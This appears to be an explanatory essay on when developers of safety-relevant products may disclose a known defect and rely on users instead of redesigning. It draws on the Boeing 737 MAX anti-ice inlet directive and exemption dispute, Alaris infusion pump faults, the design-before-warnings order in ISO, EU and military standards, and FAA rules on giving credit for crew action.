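# When developers may disclose a known defect and rely on the user instead of removing it

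## The question, and an aircraft defect that got both answers

Developers of safety-relevant products often learn, before or after a sale, that the product fails under a particular condition. They can change the design to remove the failure, add a guard that contains it, or leave the product as it is, tell users about the condition and rely on them to avoid it. Safety standards, aviation rules and product law bear on when telling users is enough. The question is harder for software that learns its behaviour from data, because its developers often know that it fails but cannot remove the failures one by one.

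A defect in the engine anti-ice system of the Boeing 737 MAX, a single-aisle airliner in service since 2017, got both treatments. Regulators let the aircraft already in service keep flying with an instruction to pilots, but a newer model of the same family had to wait for a redesign.

### What goes wrong in the inlet

Ice that forms on the front of a jet engine can break off and go into the engine. To prevent this, the anti-ice system heats the engine housing with hot air from the engine, as Claims Journal explained in *FAA Warns of Safety Hazard from Overheating Engine Housing* (2023). Pilots have to switch the system off themselves when they leave icy conditions. On older 737s, forgetting to do so wasted some energy but did no damage. The MAX's engine inlets, the ring-shaped front ends of the housings, are carbon composite, while those on older models are metal, according to The Spokesman-Review's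 *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*.

In dry air there is no ice or water to absorb the heat, so it builds up in the structure. In June 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, received a report of flight tests and analysis showing that using anti-ice for more than five minutes in dry air could heat the inlet's inner barrel beyond its material's limit, and that the barrel could then fail. The risk arose at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine fan speed.

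The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), a binding safety order, describes the worst case. The inlet could come off in flight, possibly followed by the cowl around the fan. Debris could damage windows or the fuselage, depressurizing the cabin and endangering passengers in window seats behind the wing. It could also hit the wing or tail, which the agency wrote "could result in loss of control of the airplane". Even if it hit neither, the aircraft would have much more drag and uneven lift, and on some flights it might run out of fuel before reaching an airport.

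No airline had reported an inlet failure of this kind. But in 2018, a piece of engine housing came loose on an older Southwest Airlines 737 for a different reason, a broken fan blade. The piece shattered a window and killed the woman sitting next to it, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Boeing seeks FAA exemption from safety standard on troubled 737 Max planes* (2024).

The dangerous conditions also seem to be rare. Two people familiar with the details told The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, that damage requires a combination of level flight between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, dry air at around 10 degrees Celsius and a specific engine state. Air that warm is unusual at those heights.

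### An instruction for the aircraft in service

The FAA thought the danger serious enough to issue its August 2023 directive without first asking for public comment. The directive required airlines only to add a limit to the flight manual, prohibiting the use of engine anti-ice in flight unless the aircraft was in icing conditions or the crew expected them. The FAA estimated that this would take one hour of work per aircraft, at $85, or $34,170 for all 402 aircraft on the US register. It called the directive an interim action because Boeing was developing a modification.

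The five-minute figure comes from the FAA's description of the hazard. It is not in the new manual text, which rules out use in dry air, but pilots adopted it as a working rule. Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and spokesman for the airline's pilots' union, flew with a yellow sticky note above the navigation display to remind him to turn the system off after five minutes, because the cockpit has no alert for this. He told The Seattle Times that pilots on other aircraft quite commonly leave anti-ice on by accident.

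One part of the directive did not depend on anyone remembering the limit. Until then, an airline could, under certain conditions, dispatch an aircraft with an anti-ice valve locked open, which left the pilot no way to keep to the limit. The FAA prohibited such dispatches while it studied whether continued use would make the barrel fail.

John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, doubted that the limit was practical even for attentive crews. An aircraft skimming the cloud tops goes in and out of icing every few moments, so it is not obvious what the crew should do with the switch. Cox also pointed out that a distracted pilot may make the opposite mistake and leave the system off, fly back into cloud and collect ice on the inlet, which the engine will ingest when the heat comes back on. So the instruction lowered one risk and may have raised another, although nobody seems to have published an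 estimate of the second.

At least one major US airline monitored its MAX flights, and a senior safety official there told The Air Current in early 2024 that compliance with the limit had been mixed, because pilots in a busy cockpit have other things to do. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one anonymous official and includes no rate. Still, these were licensed professionals with a written limit and a frightening reason to obey it. If some of them exceeded the limit and no inlet broke, the rarity of the damaging conditions probably provided much of the protection that the directive had assigned to pilots.

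### A redesign for the new model

Boeing wanted the same arrangement for the MAX 7, the smallest in the family, which the FAA had not yet certified. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing had concluded the anti-ice system did not meet airworthiness rules, and in November 2023 asked for an exemption from rules on durability, strength and failures. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023), Boeing sought the exemption through 31 May 2026, while it developed and certified a design change.

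Boeing argued that the MAX had flown more than 6.5 million hours since 2017 without a report of parts coming off because of an overheated inlet. It said the failure required "multiple, independent system failures" under specific conditions, and its risk assessment rated the failure "extremely improbable", the rarest category in certification. It also argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8s and 9s already carrying passengers, because its pilots would follow the same limit.

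Two retired FAA safety engineers, Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, could not find the multiple failures. "A pilot forgetting to turn it off, that's all it takes," Jacobsen said. Dostert added that the same lapse could overheat both engines at once. Both men advise the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a group that a former Boeing manager founded and that opposed the exemption. The disagreement seems to be about whether a forgotten switch counts as a failure. Boeing's assessment would make sense if Boeing assumed that pilots follow the manual, because then equipment would have to break before the inlet overheated. Engineers call this operator credit, which means counting an expected human response as a safety measure when they judge a design. Without that credit, a single lapse is enough to overheat the inlet in some air conditions.

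The flight record gives Boeing only limited support. With no events in 6.5 million hours, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of hours) rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in two million hours, while "extremely improbable" conventionally means about one in a billion hours. Still, crews had no reason to hurry with the switch during most of those hours, which were flown before August 2023, and this suggests that the dangerous combination seldom occurs.

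Cox accepted the instruction for the existing fleet but still recommended that the FAA refuse the exemption. The MAX 8 and 9 were already in service, so the only alternative to the manual limit was to ground them, which he thought excessive. No airline had yet received the new aircraft, so the alternative there was to wait. This is a good answer to Boeing's argument from equal safety, because although the new aircraft would carry the same risk per flight as the MAX 8 and 9, avoiding that risk would be much less disruptive.

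Senator Tammy Duckworth, a pilot who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, also warned that an exemption would give Boeing less reason to hurry with the repair. In the same letter to the FAA, which her office published with *Duckworth Urges FAA to Deny Boeing's Brazen Request* (2024), she objected to certifying an airliner with "a single point of failure subject to human error". Boeing withdrew the petition on 29 January 2024. According to CBS News' *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7*, the company remained confident that its proposal was safe but would now complete an engineering solution during certification. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, called this "good news".

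Earlier that month a door plug had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and Boeing's customers and suppliers already thought the request was politically hopeless. The FAA never ruled on it. The episode therefore does not settle whether Boeing's reliance on pilots would have met the legal test.

The repair took longer than the year Boeing expected in January 2024. The Air Current reported in 2025 that Boeing's preferred solution had created another safety issue in testing and that the engineers had to start again. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, explained that any change around the inlet can disturb the airflow into the engine, according to FlightGlobal. On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it had certified the MAX 7, after requiring a redesigned anti-ice system that keeps the inlet from overheating. The exemption Boeing had asked for would have ended two months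 earlier, so Boeing would have needed an extension.

### Whether the older aircraft must now change

Boeing announced in *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) that it will build the new system into every MAX model and retrofit the aircraft already in service. Aviación al Día's *Boeing nears engine anti-ice redesign approval* (2026) reports that the retrofit involves new wiring, but most of the physical work fits into one maintenance shift. Boeing has been discussing a flexible schedule with regulators so that airlines can do the work during heavy maintenance they have already planned.

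That plan does not yet seem to be a legal requirement. The 2023 directive noted only that the FAA might consider more rulemaking once a modification was available, and no order requiring the anti-ice retrofit appears to have followed by early December 2026. When the FAA certified the larger MAX 10 in October 2026, it did trigger an obligation to update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. But AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes those updates as changes to crew alerting and to the handling of false readings from the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow, and does not include anti-ice among them.

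By July 2026, airlines had 823 MAX jets in service in the United States and nearly 2,300 worldwide, according to Business Standard's *Seats on hundreds of Boeing 737 MAX jets may need inspections* (2026). The FAA wrote its instruction as a stopgap for 402 US aircraft, but it has lasted more than three years and now covers about twice as many. Certifiers have methods for deciding how long such a stopgap may last.

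### Two duties

Boeing had a duty to tell pilots about the defect and a duty to repair it. Telling pilots took weeks and cost $85 an aircraft, while the repair took three years. The dispute was about whether Boeing, having told pilots, could deliver a new model with the defect still in it. Nobody involved questioned that pilots should know.

A developer can meet both duties, either one, or neither. Since August 2023, the defect in the MAX 8 and 9 has been disclosed but not repaired, which will change as the aircraft are retrofitted. Repair without disclosure is familiar in software, where a company can correct a fault in an update and never mention it. Users who install the update get the fix, but those who put it off don't know what they are risking. Duckworth's letter describes a case on the same aircraft in which Boeing did neither. Boeing discovered that an alert for disagreement between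 the angle sensors did not work on most MAX 8s. It failed to notify the FAA promptly, kept delivering aircraft with the fault, and disclosed it only after the first of the model's two fatal crashes.

Both duties presuppose a known defect, meaning a condition, known to the developer, under which the product can cause harm or fail to prevent it. A knife's edge is better described as an inherent hazard, because it can cut the user but the knife can't work without it. The hot inlet was not an inherent hazard, since the redesigned system does the same job without overheating.

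A developer can neither disclose nor repair a fault it has not found, and can be blamed only for not looking harder. The anti-ice flaw was unknown for the MAX's first six years in service, if the FAA is right that it was discovered in June 2023. Aviación al Día dates the discovery to 2021, but Boeing said in 2023 that the problem had only recently come to light, which agrees with the FAA's date.

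### Terms

A user is anyone who uses a product. An operator is a user with training and a licence for it, such as an airline pilot, and it is reasonable to ask more of operators than of other users. Disclosure means telling users or a regulator about a known defect through a manual, label, bulletin, training or on-screen notice. An interim measure is an instruction for users to follow until a planned repair is made.

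Safety engineers first try to design a hazard out, then guard against it, and only then warn users about it. The risk that remains afterward is the residual risk. In aviation, a failure also has a severity class (minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic), which determines how rare the failure must be. Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions in a way the developer can reasonably expect. A fairly clear example is a MAX pilot forgetting to turn off a switch that pilots of other aircraft also forget to turn off.

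A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as the software that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera image. An edge case is a rare or unusual input on which a learned component is more likely to fail, perhaps a pedestrian in a bulky carnival costume. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which a system is designed and approved, such as motorways in daylight. The anti-ice limit narrowed an operating domain by excluding dry air.

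Boeing's engineers could trace their defect to one area of the inlet and describe the altitude, temperature and fan speed that triggered it. The developer of a pedestrian detector may know only that it misses a small share of pedestrians, not which ones. That makes the defect harder to repair and leaves the developer with much less to tell the driver.

Whether people can make up for a defect they know about is partly an empirical question. Researchers have tested in experiments how people respond to warnings and how they use information about where an AI model fails. Accident investigators have reconstructed how trained crews behaved when a system left them to deal with a problem. Companies also sell driver assistance systems and AI assistants with published weaknesses, and these products provide evidence from ordinary use.

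## The rule in safety standards that design comes before warnings

On the 737 MAX, the anti-ice limit protects the inlet only when the pilots remember it. The redesigned system protects the inlet on every flight because it doesn't depend on their memory. For the same reason, safety standards put design first, then guards, then warnings.

An earlier edition of the machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2003) puts design first because protection that is part of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas guards may fail and people may defeat them or not follow instructions. Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, add that people may not see or hear a warning, may not understand it, or may understand it and still not act. Users may also forget it. These losses multiply, so if users had a 90% chance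 of success at each step of noticing, understanding, remembering and obeying a warning, it would work only about 66% of the time.

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is a good test of the rule. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told hospitals about a defect in the Alaris SE pump, whose keypad sometimes registered a digit twice when the nurse had pressed it once. A rate of 4 millilitres an hour could become 44, a potentially fatal overdose, according to the FDA's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure*. The manufacturer's notice, which appears in *Human Error?*, gives the example of 4.8 becoming 44.8 unless the user catches the error when verifying the programming.

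The order of measures is decades old. The US military issued its first system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. A later edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, listed four steps: design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and procedures and training. The current edition has five because it separates designs that remove a hazard from designs that only reduce it. American courts and the EU's AI Act also have versions of the order.

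### When a developer may move to the next step

The details of the rule vary across four texts. ISO 12100 covers machinery, and ISO (2010) summarises the edition in force as a hierarchy of measures. That edition is under revision. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage* reports that a second draft failed its vote. A third went out for comment in July 2026. ISO 14971 covers medical devices, and BSI, the British standards body, explains its steps in *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*. Medical devices sold in the EU must also satisfy Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which is law rather than a voluntary standard. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), applies to US military systems. The Air Force issued an amended version in 2023.

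| Text | What opens the next step | Where risk reduction may stop |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 (2003 wording) | Safe design is "not sufficient" | The risk is acceptable |
| BSI on ISO 14971 | Safe design is not possible; then, protective measures do not reduce the risk enough | The risk meets the manufacturer's criteria, or more control is "not practicable" and the benefits outweigh the risk |
| European Union, Annex I | Design has reduced risks "as far as possible" and some remain | Any further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk |
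| Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882E | The better measure is "not feasible" or does not do enough | The risk is at the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow |

The texts differ most on cost. MIL-STD-882E explicitly lets a programme weigh it, while the EU's definition of "as far as possible" mentions only benefit and risk. A more expensive keypad does not make an infusion pump worse for the patient, so on a literal reading of the EU definition, expense alone does not justify keeping the old one. Keeping it might be justified if the new keypad slowed nurses down in an emergency.

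ISO 14971 gives manufacturers more freedom, because they set the threshold for an acceptable risk. A pump could pass with the digit-doubling fault still in it if the fault occurred rarely enough, even if it were easy to repair. But if the risk stays above the threshold, no further control is practicable and the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, restrict its intended use (by excluding vulnerable patients, for example) or abandon it.

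MIL-STD-882E has the plainest rule for the two most serious grades of hazard. Catastrophic hazards include those that could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million. Critical hazards, the next grade down, include those that could cause a permanent partial disability. For both grades, relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment "as the only risk reduction method should be avoided". Had the standard applied to airliners, the MAX's manual limit would have been a measure of this kind.

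"Should be avoided" allows exceptions, and the rule used to be stricter. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement that draws on an Air Force handbook from 2000, gives a version that required a specific waiver before a written warning could be the only measure for such hazards.

Two other provisions in the current text limit what a programme can claim for training. First, the programme may not record a hazard as "eliminated" because of training and warnings, however good they are. The standard does not forbid it to record a lower probability, which could reduce the risk of a catastrophic hazard from "high" to "serious". Second, an authorised official must formally accept the risk before people use a system with a known hazard, and a representative of the users must also agree if the risk is serious or high. By contrast, a medical manufacturer using ISO 14971 applies acceptance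 criteria that it wrote itself.

### The European dispute over counting warnings

Once a manufacturer adds a warning, it must decide how much the warning lowers the remaining risk. European regulators and industry disagreed for years about this question of operator credit.

Suppose a pump doubles a digit once in 10,000 entries, and nurses who have read the label catch nine out of ten of these errors. If the manufacturer counts the label as reducing the risk, it records one undetected error in 100,000 entries instead of one in 10,000. If the highest rate it accepts is one in 50,000, the pump passes only because of the label.

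ISO 14971 treats "information for safety" as a risk control measure, so the label would count as one. In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected that the standard did not match the EU's medical device directives. The main text stayed the same, but the European edition, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012*, gained annexes with seven "content deviations". Under one of them, manufacturers were not to "attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users". Under others, they could not take economic considerations into account and had to apply every type of measure that improved safety, even after the risk had become acceptable.

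The argument against counting warnings as risk reduction came from the wording of the directives, which required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. On this reading, the information came after risk reduction was finished, so it could not lower the risk. LRQA, a certification company, concluded that a risk score should not fall if the only additional control is a label or a warning in the instructions. The annexes applied only to devices sold in Europe, so the same label could lower a pump's recorded risk in Canada but not in Germany.

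Industry replied jointly with several notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess devices before they go on sale in the EU. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) relied on a distinction from guidance by ISO (2013). Information for safety tells the user what to do or avoid to prevent a dangerous situation, while disclosure of residual risk describes the danger that remains. On the pump, "check the displayed rate before starting" would be information for safety, and "this keypad may register a digit twice" would be disclosure.

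The group agreed that disclosing a risk does not count as reducing it. It wanted instructions to count, with their effect recorded in the manufacturer's file, and wanted assessors to ask whether the manufacturer had shown that they worked. Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, also accepted that warnings could help as control measures and asked whether manufacturers had evaluated them. On cost, the group pointed out that the main directive's preamble called for "technical and economical considerations". The Commission did not accept the paper.

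The distinction between instructions and descriptions of remaining danger seems sound to the extent that an instruction can prevent an overdose and a description may not. It isn't always clear, because a nurse who learns that digits double may start checking without being told to. Requiring evidence that the label works is probably more important than deciding which kind it is. Without a test, anyone who credits the label with reducing risk is only assuming that nurses will be careful.

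The EU has since replaced the directives. Annex I of the new Regulation lists information for safety as the last of three means of reducing risk and puts the duty to inform users of residual risks in a separate sentence. This removes most of the textual basis for the 2012 objection. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* reports that the standard received new annexes in December 2021, and according to Critical Catalyst's *Amendment to the European Standard for Risk Management of Medical Devices*, they contain no content deviations. The entry *EN ISO 14971:2019* in Information system Product regulation, the Czech government's standards database, lists the standard as harmonised under the Regulation. So a manufacturer in Europe can apparently count a safety instruction as reducing risk again, but ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that the instruction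 works.

The remaining conflict is over when a manufacturer may stop reducing a risk. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* points out that the standard lets a manufacturer stop once the risk falls below its own threshold, while the Regulation requires reduction as far as possible. The Regulation prevails, because the 2021 annexes require the manufacturer's criteria to comply with it. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran singles out one change to Annex I, an express reference to cybersecurity.

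### The infusion pump, step by step

A developer who found the double digits before selling the pump would first record the hazard, an infusion at ten times the intended rate or more. The developer would then estimate how often it might happen and how badly it could hurt patients.

The natural design measure is a keypad that registers each press as one digit. For example, the pump's software could ignore a repeat of the same digit within a small fraction of a second. ISO 14971 requires the developer to check whether a measure creates new risks, and this one can. If the software ignores repeats for too long, a nurse who presses 4 twice to enter 44 will get 4, and the patient will receive too little of the drug.

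To catch doubled digits that still get through, the developer could add a guard, such as a maximum rate for each drug above which the pump won't start. This would stop a mistaken 44 if no patient should receive the drug that fast, but not if 44 is a normal rate for some patients. An alarm for unusual rates would catch more errors, but it works only if the nurse responds. The EU Regulation counts alarms among protective measures, while MIL-STD-882E ranks warning devices below engineered safety features.

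The developer may then rely on a warning for errors that neither the new keypad nor the rate limit prevents. The label can tell users to compare the displayed rate with the prescription before starting the pump. Putting the same label on the old keypad without trying to improve it would be hard to justify under the EU Regulation, because a keypad that registers each press once is ordinary technology and unlikely to make the pump less useful.

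The developer also has to record its reasons in a file. Under ISO 14971, this risk management file covers the hazard, the estimated risk before and after each measure, and proof that each measure is in place and works. For the label, the proof might be a trial in which nurses program a pump that sometimes doubles a digit. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group also wanted manufacturers to document the options in order of priority and the point at which they stopped reducing the risk. MIL-STD-882E requires a similar record, called a hazard tracking system, which lists the measures a programme identified, the measures it selected, and every formal acceptance of risk.

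Hospitals had already bought the real Alaris pump when its defect came to light. The FDA had the pumps at the company's facility seized but left those in hospitals in place because it feared a shortage. The company promised a warning label and, later, a permanent correction. The FDA believed that nurses could use the pumps safely if they followed the company's instructions, but it called the solution "not ideal" for a busy hospital. It left each hospital to decide whether to use other pumps in the meantime. Any corrected design first had to pass testing and FDA review.

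As with the MAX aircraft in service, the instruction was justified by the harm or disruption that withdrawing the equipment would cause. This justification did not depend on a label being as good as a repair. The standards apply again when a defect emerges after sale. The EU Regulation requires manufacturers to amend their control measures if necessary, and MIL-STD-882E requires a new acceptance of the revised risk, but neither sets a deadline for a repair.

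Manufacturers can even supply new parts that have the old defect, along with interim instructions. In August 2020 the manufacturer of a later Alaris model warned that fluid could make keys stick or stop responding, which the FDA attributed to the device's design. Hospitals could order free replacement keypads, but according to the FDA (2020) notice, these would have the affected design until a redesigned keypad was cleared. Meanwhile, staff were told to wring out cleaning cloths and not to spray the device.

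### A rule of thumb

Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the order, wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research" and was not a scientific law. Barnett argued that cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that no one can design out or guard against, and that putting a warning on each would make all the warnings ineffective. In Compliance's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*, which quotes Barnett, adds that the order does not tell a manufacturer when a warning is good enough. The article's writer helped defend chain saw guards in the 1980s and writes largely from the manufacturers' side, but this criticism is fair, because "feasible" and "practicable" leave most of the decision to whoever applies them. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly argues that the military standard has little detail on which measures suit which level of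 risk.

Guards and redesigns also have problems. Some chain saws had a guard on the tip of the bar to prevent kickback, in which the saw jumps toward the user's face. Users had to remove the guard for certain cuts, and many did not put it back. A redesign can replace one hazard with another, as in Laughery and Wogalter's hypothetical example of a nonflammable hairspray that is highly toxic to the eyes.

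In Compliance also describes a warning that seems to have worked. After small children crawled into electrical transformer boxes left unlocked, manufacturers added a label designed to frighten children and alert parents. The writer knows of no child hurt by a labelled box since the early 1980s. But the manufacturers also made the boxes harder to open, so this record can't be credited to the label alone.

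Green, in *Safety Hierarchy*, accepts that the order is a rule of thumb but justifies it by how much each measure depends on users' behavior. Design changes and tamper-proof guards do not depend on it, removable guards depend on it somewhat, and warnings and training depend on it almost entirely. The more a measure depends on users, the less reliable it is, although enforcement can help, as when drivers slow down for a police officer with a radar gun. Green also argues that warnings work worst where people see no danger. This is a particular problem for the pump, since a nurse who pressed 4 once has no obvious reason to suspect that it registered as 44. Experiments on compliance can test how large these differences are.

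The history of gas water heaters supports Green's ranking, because the industry started with warnings and then found that it needed a redesign. Vapour from spilled gasoline could reach the pilot light and explode. The industry began with new labels and a public education programme, and four years later decided to enclose and raise the pilot light as well. The whole effort took 17 years. In Compliance presents the case as an example of how hard the ranking is to apply.

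Laughery and Wogalter answer part of the criticism by arguing that a developer can combine measures, since a better design may still need a guard or a warning. Removing a hazard also does not always mean removing a useful feature. Car manuals tell passengers not to recline their seats while the car is moving, because the shoulder belt then no longer holds them, but most people do not know about the danger. Manufacturers kept the feature because customers want it and tired drivers can use it to rest. An interlock that allows the seat to recline only when the car is stopped with the engine off would prevent the danger and still let drivers rest.

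Barnett's point about too many warnings is a good reason not to label every remote hazard. It is also a reason to put design before warnings where a redesign is possible, because each hazard a developer designs out leaves one fewer warning to divide the user's attention.

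## How certifiers give credit for operator action, and for how long

A European manufacturer may count a pump's warning label as reducing risk if the manufacturer verifies that the label works. Similarly, if an aircraft manufacturer shows that the crew will notice a failure and deal with it in time, certifiers treat the failure as less severe and allow it to occur more often.

### Severity classes and failure rates

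The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect in September 2024, is the current US rule on how rare failures of each severity class must be in an airliner's systems. The FAA's circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains how to comply, but manufacturers may use another method if the FAA accepts it.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
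|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

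The figure of one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s and the national rules that followed. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that design and systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA still uses this figure, but a calculation that meets it does not make a design acceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

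There is also a requirement without a number. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### A failure that the crew can contain

Suppose a fuel valve can stick open and let fuel drain from one wing to the other. If nobody intervenes, the aircraft eventually becomes too unbalanced to control, which is a catastrophic failure. This must not happen more than about once in a billion flight hours, and one stuck valve must not be enough to cause it.

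The manufacturer adds an alert and a procedure that gives the crew 20 minutes to close a second valve by hand. Once the crew has closed it, the flight continues with smaller margins and more work in the cockpit. If the FAA accepts that crews will do this, the failure is classified as major and is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as before. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the valve could stick ten times a year instead of once in a thousand years. The ban on single failures no longer applies to the valve, and the manufacturer may need less analysis, because a good service record with similar equipment is usually enough for a major failure.

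When certifiers give credit for operator action, safety depends partly on the alert that prompts it. If a stuck valve without an alert would be catastrophic, the two must occur together less than once in a billion hours. If the valve sticks once in 100,000 hours, the alert can be out of action no more than about one time in 10,000.

The circular also warns manufacturers not to use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design". They must consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. This warning is hard to reconcile fully with the example, because the benefit of the credit is that the valve can be less reliable. The circular gives no test for when crew action has become a substitute for sound design, so the manufacturer and the FAA have to use their judgment.

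### The conditions for credit

Before relying on the crew to act, the manufacturer must verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indication in all relevant situations and that pilots will recognise it. It must also be reasonable to expect pilots to complete the action successfully and in time.

The FAA considers the information pilots get, the complexity of the action and the pilots' response time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or jeopardise other safety tasks, and the flight manual must describe it. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists assess these points together, using any available service experience. In complex cases, they may need a simulator or flight test to confirm their conclusions. If crews cannot perform the required action, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

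The fuel valve would probably qualify, because the crew gets a clear alert, has 20 minutes to act and needs to move one control. It probably would not if the crew had to infer the imbalance from two gauges during a landing. The definition of a hazardous failure also limits this credit, because it includes conditions so demanding that pilots can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely.

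The circular does not require an estimate of how often crews will get the action wrong, because the FAA does not currently consider such estimates feasible. If pilots can recognise the indication and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may give full credit by treating the action as done; otherwise it gives none.

This can hide a large risk. If the valve sticks once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 fails to respond, the aircraft is lost once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that rate, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to respond, which is a hard standard for people to meet.

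The FAA has a reasonable argument for leaving the number out. In a literature review for the agency, *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) found no valid method or data source that reliably predicts how pilots behave in actual operations. Performance varies with the task, training, fatigue, workload and other factors, so a figure from one group of pilots may not apply to another. But researchers at MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, are modelling how likely pilots are to fail a procedure because they run out of time or make a mistake, and see certification as one possible use. Nuclear plants already include estimates of operator error in their risk assessments, although the estimates are quite uncertain.

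Even without a reliable estimate, a manufacturer could work backward, as with the valve, and report what rate of missed responses its design can tolerate. A design that can tolerate one in 100 is better than one that tolerates one in 10,000, but under the circular both can get the same credit.

The circular also classifies a pilot's omission as an error, not a failure. Errors can contribute to a dangerous condition, but the ban on single failures applies to components. This distinction may help explain why Boeing and its critics disagreed about how to count a forgotten anti-ice switch, although the circular appeared after Boeing had withdrawn its petition.

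### Checking the assumptions since the 737 MAX

In two fatal 737 MAX crashes, pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. In 2019, after the crashes, the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating such assumptions. An industry working group later reviewed this and other recommendations in the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

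A common assumption was that a pilot would respond correctly to a fault within four seconds. It seems to have come from guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and one to three seconds to react. But unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming, an airline pilot on a routine flight does not expect a fault. An international panel that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX's certification found no studies supporting the figures.

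Cardosi and colleagues describe simulator studies from the early 1980s that led to a longer allowance. Pilots on one aircraft type took eight to eleven seconds to begin acting on an urgent alert: two to three to detect it, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to start doing it. The review advises treating simulator results as a best case. In a small study reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed.

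In 2020, Congress passed a law that, as the FAA (2021) summarised it, bars the agency from certifying a new airliner type unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how fast pilots respond to abnormal conditions. Test data, analysis or another technical method must support those assumptions. However, under the text of the law, which GAMA reproduces, the prohibition takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review. The 2024 circular already includes a requirement to document pilot response times.

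Several groups have since written methods for checking the assumptions. FlightGlobal reported on a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposal covering how crews recognise and diagnose a failure, as well as how they act. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers a procedure for identifying likely crew errors and judging their severity. The *WG-63 SG-2* page of EUROCAE, a European standards group, lists a draft report on human considerations in hazard assessments, with a target date of June 2026.

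GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives the most specific advice on whom to test. It recommends three to five crews for certification tests, including crews from the certification authority, and more crews within that range for novel or complex designs. Some pilots should have close to the minimum flight hours for the aircraft, and others more than 3,000. The sample should mix captains and first officers and, where practical, include pilots from two or three regions, cultures or language backgrounds. Test pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenarios should not be subjects.

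Participants need enough training that the manufacturer can't blame a problem on their ignorance of the system. But the training should not emphasize one alert so much that they expect it in the test. The advice is voluntary, and GAMA acknowledges that representative pilots are expensive and hard to schedule.

Tests of this size can show that a procedure is confusing, but they cannot show that crews rarely fail to respond. If all five crews succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With three crews, the limit is 63%. These tests are probably good enough for finding design problems, which is their main purpose, but they are very weak support for treating the crew's response as certain.

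Airlines could supply much more evidence from ordinary flights. In recommendations published by the FAA (2022), an advisory committee proposed that manufacturers tell operators the assumptions behind their safety assessments and use operators' feedback to check them. An airline that knew an aircraft's approval depended on pilots closing a valve within 20 minutes could report when crews took longer. The FAA replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards on how crews interact with aircraft systems.

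Credit for crew action depends on alerts, which are not yet fully understood. In an October 2024 report published by the FAA (2024), advisers called for urgent research on how alerts can best direct a crew's attention and response. They expected the work to take several years.

### Drivers and reactor operators

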